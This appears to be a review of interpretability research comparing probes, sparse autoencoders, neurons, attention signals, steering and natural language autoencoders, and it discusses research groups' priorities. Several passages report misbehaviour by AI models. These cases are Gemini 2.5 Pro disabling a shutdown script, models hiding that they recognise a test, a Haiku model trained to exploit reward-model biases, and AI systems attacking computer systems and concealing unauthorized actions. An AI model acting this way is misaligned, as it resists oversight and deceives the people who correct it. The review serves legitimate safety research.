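Claims about a model's unspoken beliefs are the hardest to check. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had NLA explanations suggesting that Opus 4.6 was treating the situation as a test. On seven of those ten, the model never said so. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, but both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the topic of a text can affect the result. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction. This is better evidence than a difference between types of text because steering changes the activations directly, though it may also change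 what the model writes.

In another experiment, a version of Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Explanations of its activations sometimes named that study, even on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" The name can't have come from the prompt or from the NLA's own training texts. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained information about the study, and the name may have come from them rather than from the activation.

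Other describers have similar problems. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that in Patchscopes, familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a prompt on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer explanations that don't answer a question, partly because a describer can base a guess on the question.

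Checking a description against the text also can't prove that the description is wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that if a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, the description is probably wrong, but the model could still have been representing dogs.

A stricter test needs a model whose hidden state has a known outward sign. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a marker in the model's output as that sign and tries to predict it from activations at the start of the reply. The J-lens readout based on Anthropic's method had a median AUROC of 0.53 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. A version with an extended word list had a median of 0.72, so the choice of words to look for made a large difference. On one of the benchmarks, WildChat, the extended readout reached 0.82, while an activation oracle,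 which can write full answers, reached only 0.56.

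## Which representation does best when several are tried on the same task?

A representation is hard to judge from experiments that study it alone, because another might have done better on the same task. Researchers have therefore compared representations directly at detecting a property, locating a variable that the model uses, and steering the model's behaviour. In all of these tests, the researcher names the property in advance, so the results don't show how well a method finds properties that nobody thought to look for.

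The methods in these comparisons often use different amounts of labelled data. A probe learns from examples labelled positive or negative, whereas neurons and SAE units exist before anyone labels the examples. Researchers can use labels to build the units, choose among them, or train a classifier on them. If a method that uses labels beats one that doesn't, the labels may explain the result better than the representation does.

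### Detecting wrong answers about images

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests which internal signals distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It compares attention patterns with hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which answer questions about images. The main benchmark, POPE, has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

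They scored each signal by its AUROC, which compares the scores a detector gives to randomly chosen right and wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose a detector gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can't get a high AUROC by calling every answer right, even if most of them are. But the AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise at a given threshold.

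Many people assume that a model is more trustworthy when its attention map looks sharp. To test this, Mann and colleagues averaged the attention weights in each layer over all heads and all tokens of the answer. This left one map per layer, with a share $m_s$ of the attention on each patch $s$ of the image. They measured how spread out the map was by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

With four patches, the entropy of the attention is 1.39 if each patch gets a quarter of it and 0.17 if one gets 97% and the others 1% each. The second measure was the number of separate regions among the patches with the most attention. On a pooled set of 3,090 examples, entropy and the number of regions had correlations with correctness of −0.012 and 0.001, neither significantly different from zero.

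On POPE, the AUROC of each signal was as follows:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe on one layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Only the probe was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so the gap between the first row and the last mixes the effect of the representation with the effect of labels. For a fairer comparison, Mann and colleagues used the same labels to train a small neural network on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information about correctness, but this classifier extracted much less from them than the probe did from a single hidden state.

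The 0.725 may underestimate how well attention can do. Averaging over heads had already removed any differences between them, and the network had 18,432 inputs, compared with 4,096 for the probe. If the researchers split the 1,000 POPE questions as they did for their other probes, the network had only 600 training examples.

The hidden-state results also vary widely. The 0.956 comes from LLaVA's best layer, which the researchers chose on separate validation data. They also report an AUROC of only 0.620 for a linear probe on what appears to be the final hidden state, which is below that of the attention classifier. They don't explain the difference.

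On PaliGemma, sampling ten answers and checking whether they agreed was a better detector than the probe, though it took ten times as much computation. Across four benchmarks and three models, the probe beat the model's own output probability in only 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, the output probability had an AUROC of 0.892 and the probe had 0.795.

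Mann and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how far the correct answer's score was above that of the highest-scoring alternative. This margin had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. It can help researchers find the layer where the answer emerges, but it can't be used to warn users that an answer is wrong, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

### Why necessary attention can be uninformative

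When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so accuracy depended on the information in those patches. Masking the same number of random patches would show how much of the drop comes from losing the most-attended patches rather than from losing any 30% of the image.

This result is compatible with the near-zero correlations. Suppose a model attends to the right object on all of 100 questions and answers 80 of them correctly. Hiding the object would lower its accuracy, so the attended patches are necessary. But the attention maps look the same for all 100 questions, so they can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The errors arise later, when the model uses the information it has retrieved. For example, when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma focused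 sharply on the dog but wrongly answered "No". The hidden-state probe flagged this answer as unreliable.

Using focused attention as a sign of a correct answer would misjudge some of LLaVA's answers. About 22% of its correct answers came with widely spread attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. In about 15% of a sample of 100 failures, the attention was tightly focused on the relevant object.

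The probe's success doesn't show that the models rely on the coordinates it reads. In LLaVA, disabling the five coordinates that most influenced a sparse version of the probe lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or only four questions out of 200. Disabling five random coordinates had no effect. PaliGemma's accuracy fell by one percentage point when the researchers set 1,000 random coordinates out of 2,048 to zero in the layer they had chosen for its probe. Information about correctness may be spread widely enough to survive this, or other layers may compensate.

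### Detecting false answers from attention sinks

Attention did considerably better in a study of text. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, looked for hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Their method, SinkProbe, has three steps:

1. For every token in every head, calculate a sink score, which is the average attention weight that the token receives from later tokens. If three later tokens give it weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is 0.8.
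2. Keep the $k$ highest scores in each head, without recording which tokens they belong to.
3. Train a logistic regression on the scores from all heads, using answers labelled as correct or hallucinated.

Binkowski and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets of factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers by comparing them with reference answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 672 attention heads, keeping ten scores per head gives 6,720 numbers per answer.

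SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896. It beat six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over the runner-up was less than 2% in 21 of those 23. Several of the other detectors measure something closely related, including one that uses the sink score minus a token's attention weight on itself.

These results are consistent with the finding that sharpness is uninformative, because the sharpness measures averaged over heads and used no labels, while SinkProbe keeps the heads separate and uses labels to learn which ones matter. When Binkowski and colleagues added a penalty that removes unhelpful inputs, the classifier kept only 1% to 4% of the scores. A few heads can therefore carry information about errors even if average sharpness doesn't.

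Binkowski and colleagues did not test a probe on hidden states, so their study can't show whether attention is as good a source of information as hidden states. Comparing their figures with LLaVA's 0.956 would be misleading, because the models, questions and labels all differ.

A detector that uses sink scores can also work well without showing why an answer is wrong. The highest sink score in a head nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, usually the marker that opens the text. The other high-scoring tokens are mostly spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers. Sink scores might partly reflect an answer's length or format, either of which could predict errors on its own, so a classifier trained only on length and format would be a useful control.

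Binkowski and colleagues use the word "sink" more loosely than Su and colleagues, who reserve it for tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. Binkowski and colleagues' classifier relied most on tokens that had long value vectors as well as high attention, so these tokens probably contribute a lot. They note that this is a correlation and that only interventions could show whether such tokens cause hallucinations.

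### SAE features and neurons as detectors

An SAE computes its activations from the same vector that an ordinary probe uses, so it can't add information about the input. It could still make a property easier to find. If one unit already stands for "harmful request", a classifier might need only a few labelled examples to learn to detect such requests.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) units with standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, using more than 100 datasets. The tests included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

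Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. A single SAE unit did much worse, and a probe on about 20 SAE units did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

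Differences in labels can't explain these results, because the probes on SAE units and the probes on raw activations learned from the same labelled examples. The studies are therefore good evidence that the extra step of using an SAE usually isn't worthwhile when a researcher knows what to detect and has labels for it.

Neurons can be used to build a detector without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and J-lens readouts of what they add to the residual stream. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

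The first comparison is fair because keyword search needs no labels either. The second is less informative about neurons as a representation, since a classifier trained on the same neurons' activations might do as well as the others.

### Locating the variable behind an answer

A detector only has to read a property, while a method for locating a causal variable also has to find the part of an activation that the model uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks methods of the second kind, using causal abstraction to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

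For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose one question has options labelled A to D and the fourth is right, so the model outputs "D". A second question has options labelled P to S and the second is right, so the answer is "Q". If a researcher patches only the position from the second question into the first, the model should output "B". If they patch only the letter, it should output "Q". A method therefore has to separate position from letter, two variables that normally go together.

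The score is interchange accuracy, and the benchmark compares five ways of choosing what to patch:

- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the training examples to build new directions for the variable.
- Three other methods start with units that already exist, namely the activation's own coordinates, its principal components, or the units of a published SAE. Each learns from the training examples which of these units to patch.
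- The simplest method patches the whole activation.

The table gives interchange accuracy in percent, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Carried digit" is the digit a person would carry when adding two-digit numbers.

| Units patched | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions built by DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
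| Coordinates | 63 (84) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE units | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on most variables. But it was the only method that used labels to build its units, so its lead doesn't show that directions are better than SAE units in general. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods.

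The comparison between coordinates, principal components and SAE units is much cleaner, because the labels and the procedure for choosing units were the same for all three. SAE units were usually no better than coordinates and often worse. Principal components did especially badly on the multiple-choice task with only about 100 examples. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this was too few to calculate the components well.

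Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron", and on most tasks those coordinates came from the residual stream. Their result is therefore little evidence about MLP neurons, which some researchers now consider readable. It arguably reflects worse on SAEs than a comparison with MLP neurons would, since the residual stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary. However, the benchmark measures how well a method isolates a variable, not how readable it makes that variable, and the procedure can select a large set of coordinates that nobody could interpret one by one.

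The ranking also depends on whether scores are averaged over layers. On a set of grade-school science questions, patching Gemma's whole activation at the best layer transferred the answer letter 100% of the time, compared with 94% for DAS. By a late enough layer, the activation at the last token contains little besides the answer letter that affects the output, so DAS has little to separate. DAS has a clearer advantage in layers where several variables are still present.

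A low score for every method can mean that the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm. The carried digit in addition is the most likely example. Patching the carry from "30+47" (zero) into "17+25" (one) should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma, no method did better than chance, and in Llama even DAS reached only 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. The first possibility fits the evidence from Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses circular representations to add numbers.

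### Better scores from more flexible maps

A public competition later used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, but only one team, with two methods, worked on locating causal variables. That team improved on the earlier results by mapping activations into a low-dimensional space and by using nonlinear maps.

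The improvement may mean that some variables don't lie along straight directions. But it could also come from the flexibility of the maps, since Sutter and colleagues got high scores from nonlinear maps even in randomly initialised models. Their maps also worked on new examples, so the competition's use of hidden test examples doesn't rule this out.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. The researchers tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on concepts taken from the written labels of SAE units. A language model then rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it still followed the user's instruction ($i$), and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

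$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning methods that change the model or its activations in more complicated ways. Among methods that add a single direction, ReFT-r1, which the researchers trained for both steering and detection, did best. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, scored well below ReFT-r1, and SAE units scored lower still.

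This ranking doesn't separate the effect of the representation from the effect of the labels. The researchers trained ReFT-r1 and calculated the difference-in-means from examples written for each concept. For SAEs, they used the unit whose label named the concept, without checking whether adding its direction would produce that concept. Because a label can be a poor guide to a unit's effect, an SAE's low score may reflect a bad choice of unit rather than a bad dictionary.

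*AxBench* partly tests whether labels help in choosing an SAE unit. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the unit that best detected each concept, detection scores improved greatly and came close to those of supervised methods, but steering scores did not improve.

In a 2025 study, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov chose SAE units for their effect on the model's output. This made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective, in the same range as supervised methods. They used the same dictionary as before, so much of the original gap between SAEs and supervised methods came from the choice of units.

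Other units can also steer well without labels. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) starts from a table $A$ of a layer's neuron activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximates it as a product:

$$A \approx Z Y, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature made from a small group of neurons that are active together, and $Y$ records how strongly each feature is present at each token. In experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered better than both SAE units and difference-in-means. A method that builds its units without labels can therefore beat a supervised one, although *AxBench* shows that difference-in-means is a fairly easy supervised method to beat.

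Shone and Dunlap found that adding single neurons' output vectors to the stream steered about as well as trained methods. They chose the neurons using J-lens readouts of those vectors, so, like the 2025 study of SAE units, they took account of what a unit writes. These results make it doubtful that SAE units failed on *AxBench* because directions learned without labels are unsuitable for steering. However, the studies used different models, concepts and baselines, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

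### How large is the effect of labels?

Measuring the effect of labels requires keeping the representation fixed. The study of attention sinks comes close to this with two detectors based on how much attention each token gives itself. One averages this quantity into a single score without using labels, while the other trains a classifier on it. The trained detector had a higher AUROC in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.04 to 0.15 and by about 0.09 on average. SinkProbe's lead over the next-best detector was usually much smaller.

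Some of the 0.09 difference comes from the trained version having separate values for different heads, which the single score averages together. But the trained version needed labels to learn which heads were reliable. A trained detector and an untrained one can therefore easily differ by this much even if both use the same kind of information.

The comparisons differ in how well they separate the two effects:

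| Comparison | Do both sides use the same labels? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's attention sharpness and hidden-state probe | No | Amount of detail kept |
| LLaVA's trained attention classifier and hidden-state probe | Yes | Type of classifier, number of inputs |
| Probes on SAE units and on raw activations | Yes | Little |
| Neurons and trained classifiers for harmful text | No | Number of inputs |
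| DAS and SAE units in MIB | Yes, but only DAS builds its units from them | Freedom to choose any direction |
| SAE units and coordinates in MIB | Yes | Little |
| SAE units and trained directions in *AxBench* | No | How researchers chose the unit |

In the two rows where little besides the representation differs, the results count against SAE units, both for detecting known properties and for locating known variables. No comparison here tests MLP neurons as cleanly. A researcher could fill that gap by training the same kind of classifier on the neurons, SAE units and hidden states of one layer, first with ten labelled examples and then with hundreds or thousands. If neurons did better with ten examples but lost their lead with a thousand, their advantage would be that they need fewer labels. If they did worse at every number of examples, they would be a worse basis for detecting that property.

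## How do researchers match a representation to a question?

A benchmark ranking only helps a researcher whose question resembles the benchmark task. For other questions, Mueller and colleagues offer more general criteria in the final version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (March 2026). They call any internal unit through which an input affects the output a "mediator", whether it is a whole layer or a single direction. They argue that the best mediator depends on the study's purpose.

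A study may aim to explain how a model does something, to verify a hypothesis about how, or to find where it happens, often so that researchers can edit or steer the model. For all these aims, a good unit is sparse (it involves little of the network), general (it accounts for many kinds of input), selective (it accounts for little besides the behaviour in question) and faithful to the original model.

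An explanation also needs units that people can understand. A hypothesis test does not need them, because the researcher already has an explanation and only has to check whether interventions change the behaviour as it predicts. For editing, the edited model's performance matters most, including on unfamiliar inputs.

### From layers to nonlinear features

In practice, a researcher also has to consider how fine the units are, how many there are to search, whether finding them takes training or labels, and how to change them to test a claim. Here is how this works out for Llama 3.1 8B, with the coarsest units first:

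| Unit | Number in the model | Training or labels needed | How to test a claim about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | None | Replace its output at one position |
| Attention head | 1,024 | None | Remove or replace its output |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | None to find it, but describing it takes work | Rescale its activation |
| Direction or flat subspace | Infinitely many | Labels for a probe, contrasting pairs for DAS, unlabelled activations for an SAE | Add, remove or patch along it |
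| Nonlinear feature | Infinitely many, with no fixed form | Training, and usually labels | Map the activation to new coordinates, change them and map back |

Testing units one at a time takes at least one run of the model for each. That is easy for 32 layers but slow for 458,752 neurons, and testing every pair of neurons would take about 105 billion runs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of changing a unit's activation from $z_1$ to $z_2$ with a gradient:

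$$m(z_2) - m(z_1) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\,(z_2 - z_1)$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the neurons. If a neuron's gradient is 0.5 and its activation differs by 4 between two inputs, the estimated effect is 2. But if the effect levels off after the first unit of change, the true effect is 0.5. So researchers still need to run the real intervention on the neurons they select.

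Researchers can search whole layers quickly but learn little from them. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but replaces layer 10's output at every position with its output for the same question about Oakland. The model has to answer "Sacramento", because nothing from the original question gets past layer 10. The same would happen at any other layer, so the researcher learns nothing about layer 10 in particular. Mueller and colleagues recommend using layers mainly to narrow the search for smaller units.

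Attention heads are also easy to search, but each head's output is a vector that may serve several functions. Neurons are finer-grained units, but Mueller and colleagues consider them poorly suited to explanation because they are so often polysemantic. That judgement may need revising for MLP neurons, since the survey predates most of the 2026 work on them.

Directions can be more selective and easier to understand, but training may produce a direction that the model doesn't use. Methods such as DAS also require a hypothesis, which may be wrong without the researcher noticing. The 2024 version of the survey by Mueller and colleagues gives an example from a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that the network represented pieces as black or white. Later work found that it represented them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the representation of each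 piece switched with every turn.

Nonlinear features are the least studied. For example, a network could encode a property in a vector's length instead of its direction, and a search limited to directions could miss it. But a search that allows any nonlinear map can fit almost any hypothesis.

The 2024 survey suggests starting with directions learned without labels, such as SAE features, when researchers want to explain a behaviour but have no prior hypothesis. It recommends DAS for testing a specific hypothesis, and layers, heads or neurons for finding where something happens. Knowing where something happens doesn't always help with editing, though. The survey cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, in which the places that causal tests identified were not the best places to edit.

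### The hidden step between Dallas and Austin

A model that answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so a researcher has to look inside the model for the intermediate step, "Texas".

Two published circuits, one made of learned features and the other of neurons, provide measurements for this question. The readings for embeddings, attention, a probe and a lens in the next four paragraphs illustrate what one would expect from how these tools work, and are not results from this prompt.

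The token embedding of "Dallas" would probably be close to those of other spellings of the name and perhaps of other Texan cities. This might suggest that the model associates Dallas with Texas, but the embedding is the same in every text, so it can't show whether the model used that association to answer this question.

An attention map might show a head at the end of the prompt putting most of its weight on "Dallas". That would identify a possible route for the information, but it wouldn't show whether the head copied the city's name or its state. The map could look the same whether or not an earlier layer had already added "Texas" at that position.

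A researcher could train a linear probe to predict a city's U.S. state from the model's hidden states, using cities other than Dallas. If the probe then predicted "Texas" for Dallas, the hidden states would contain that information, but perhaps only because they contain it for any text about Dallas. To check, the researcher could run the same probe on a question about Dallas's population. If it predicted the state equally well there, its success would not be evidence that the model had retrieved the state in order to find the capital.

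A J-lens would probably show "Texas" in the middle layers and "Austin" later, much as it showed "spider" for the animal that spins webs. The newer J++-lens might be clearer, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe their results as preliminary. But "Texas" could appear in a readout just because the model associates it with Dallas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the activation would be a better test, because the answer should change to "Sacramento" if the model uses the state to find the capital.

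In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to the answer "Austin". They found learned features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for saying "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model may use both routes.

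These were transcoder features. An ordinary SAE might have one unit for Texas, several for different aspects of the state, or none. A transcoder also only approximates the model's MLPs, so its circuit may leave out part of the original computation.

Arora and colleagues traced the same question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept each neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. This left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

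These groups match the categories in the Claude circuit. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew the categories when they chose the neurons. Some of the neurons' descriptions also fit their groups only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

The interventions are more convincing. The "Texas" group has only two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted each group's supposed role, but intervening on the "state" group did not change it. These tests used a single prompt and an intervention strength chosen for each group, so a comparison with equally large changes to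 random neurons would make the evidence more convincing.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this type. By rescaling its activation, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. This is expected if the model had already computed the state and then failed to complete the last step, from state to capital.

The neuron circuit doesn't explain how the information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, because the tracing method treats the attention weights as fixed. Explaining that would require examining the queries, keys and outputs of the attention heads. The circuit also leaves 234 of the 257 neurons outside the six groups.

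### Which representation to try first

The table below gives a starting point for common kinds of question. The last column matters most because each representation can produce a convincing but wrong answer.

| Question | Try first | Main blind spot | Check that would expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two inputs as similar? | Distances between hidden states at a stated layer | A few large coordinates can hide everything else | Compare with random pairs, then standardise and repeat |
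| Which earlier position did information come from? | Attention patterns together with each head's output | Earlier layers may already have mixed the positions | Patch the head's output from another prompt |
| Is a known property present? | Linear probe | The model may not use it | Try to predict it from the text alone, and test on new kinds of input |
| Which concept does the model use as a step? | J-lens | Concepts that no single token expresses | Swap the concept and check for the matching new answer |
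| What is in the activations that nobody thought to look for? | SAE features | Missing features and misleading labels | Test near misses, then change the feature |
| Which units produce a particular choice? | MLP neurons ranked by their effect | Too many neurons to read, and fixed attention weights | Run the circuit alone, then the model without it |
| Does the model follow a proposed algorithm? | Subspaces found with DAS | The search may find a direction the model doesn't normally use | Repeat the search on an untrained network |
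| How does the model represent an ordered quantity? | Average activation for each value | The model may not calculate with the shape | Patch only the subspace that contains the shape |
| How does the model combine the parts of a sentence? | Vectors for items and their roles | The researcher must guess the roles | Leave out some pairs when fitting, then predict them |
| What is the model considering but not saying? | Natural language autoencoder | Plausible inventions | Look for the same result with another method, then change the prompt |
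| How can a researcher change a behaviour? | Prompting, then steering with a simple direction | Side effects on other tasks | Compare with random directions and test unrelated tasks |

The entry for known properties has the strongest support, because probes on raw activations generally matched or beat probes on SAE units when both were trained on the same labels. The entry for neurons depends on more recent work, mainly the finding that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits.

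The entry for combining parts relies on work by McCoy and colleagues, who found that vectors for items and roles fitted the activations of all seven large language models they examined, although they tested only one model in depth.

To study unspoken thoughts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's descriptions provide useful leads, even though their details are often wrong.

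### Starting from a practical task

Research groups also disagree about which questions to ask. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. It first tries simple methods such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and turns to more complicated ones only if these fail.

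The team's experience with SAEs was one reason. In 2024 the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active units. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data. It still considers SAEs powerful for making unexpected discoveries, such as the finding that models represent which people and places they can recall facts about.

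One of their examples needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

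In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a simple steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector.

One critic of the post argued that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should work this way, but think too many already do. They suggest setting a time limit on open-ended exploration and then testing whether its findings help with a real task. They also warn that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only flags statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

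Their evidence is strongest when researchers already know what they want to detect or change. Prompting is less useful for the Dallas question, because a model can answer "Austin" by either route. Nanda and colleagues would probably ask why the route matters before spending months studying it, and it may not matter for many uses of a model.

### Starting from the network's own neurons

Cammarata is much more optimistic about reverse-engineering. Goodfire's approach is to study a network's neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run many experiments that test explanations. If most neurons are already readable, as Cammarata argues, training a second model such as an SAE adds errors without solving a real problem.

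Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. A companion paper will give the detailed evidence for the largest models. Cammarata also cautions against reducing a network's readability to one score, since neurons differ in their roles and in how they develop.

Arora and colleagues make a similar recommendation for a more modest reason. Researchers don't yet know what a network's true features are like, so it seems prudent to find out first how useful neurons are. The group wants every new dictionary method to be compared with MLP neurons. The 2025 paper that introduced the tracing method behind the Claude circuit didn't test the method with neurons in place of transcoder features, so it is unclear how much the transcoder helped.

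Starting with neurons takes little effort, so it makes sense even if Cammarata's figure of 90% is too high. But some computations, such as character counting, may be easier to follow as shapes than neuron by neuron, and Goodfire's own researchers also study such shapes.

### Several levels of description

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also developing ways to describe model cognition at different levels of abstraction. For the Dallas question, one level might be the neurons that raise the score of "Austin", and another the sequence from city to state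 to capital.

This resembles Google DeepMind's change of direction, but the two groups have used practical tasks differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting behaviour and explores it freely with features, probes and steering. The team finds measurable tasks useful for checking an explanation at the end, but less useful for guiding the research.

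Recent incidents are one reason for Anthropic's new priorities. Lindsey cites cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was considering when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. They wouldn't need a complete list of the model's components, but a wrong description that sounds plausible could lead them to blame the wrong cause.

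The other main reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This could weaken the case for trying the simplest method first. Google DeepMind's shutdown investigation was quick because Gemini had written down the conflict between its instructions. If a newer model resolved such a conflict without writing about it, researchers could still experiment with the prompt, but they might need a probe, a lens or a natural language autoencoder to decide what to test.
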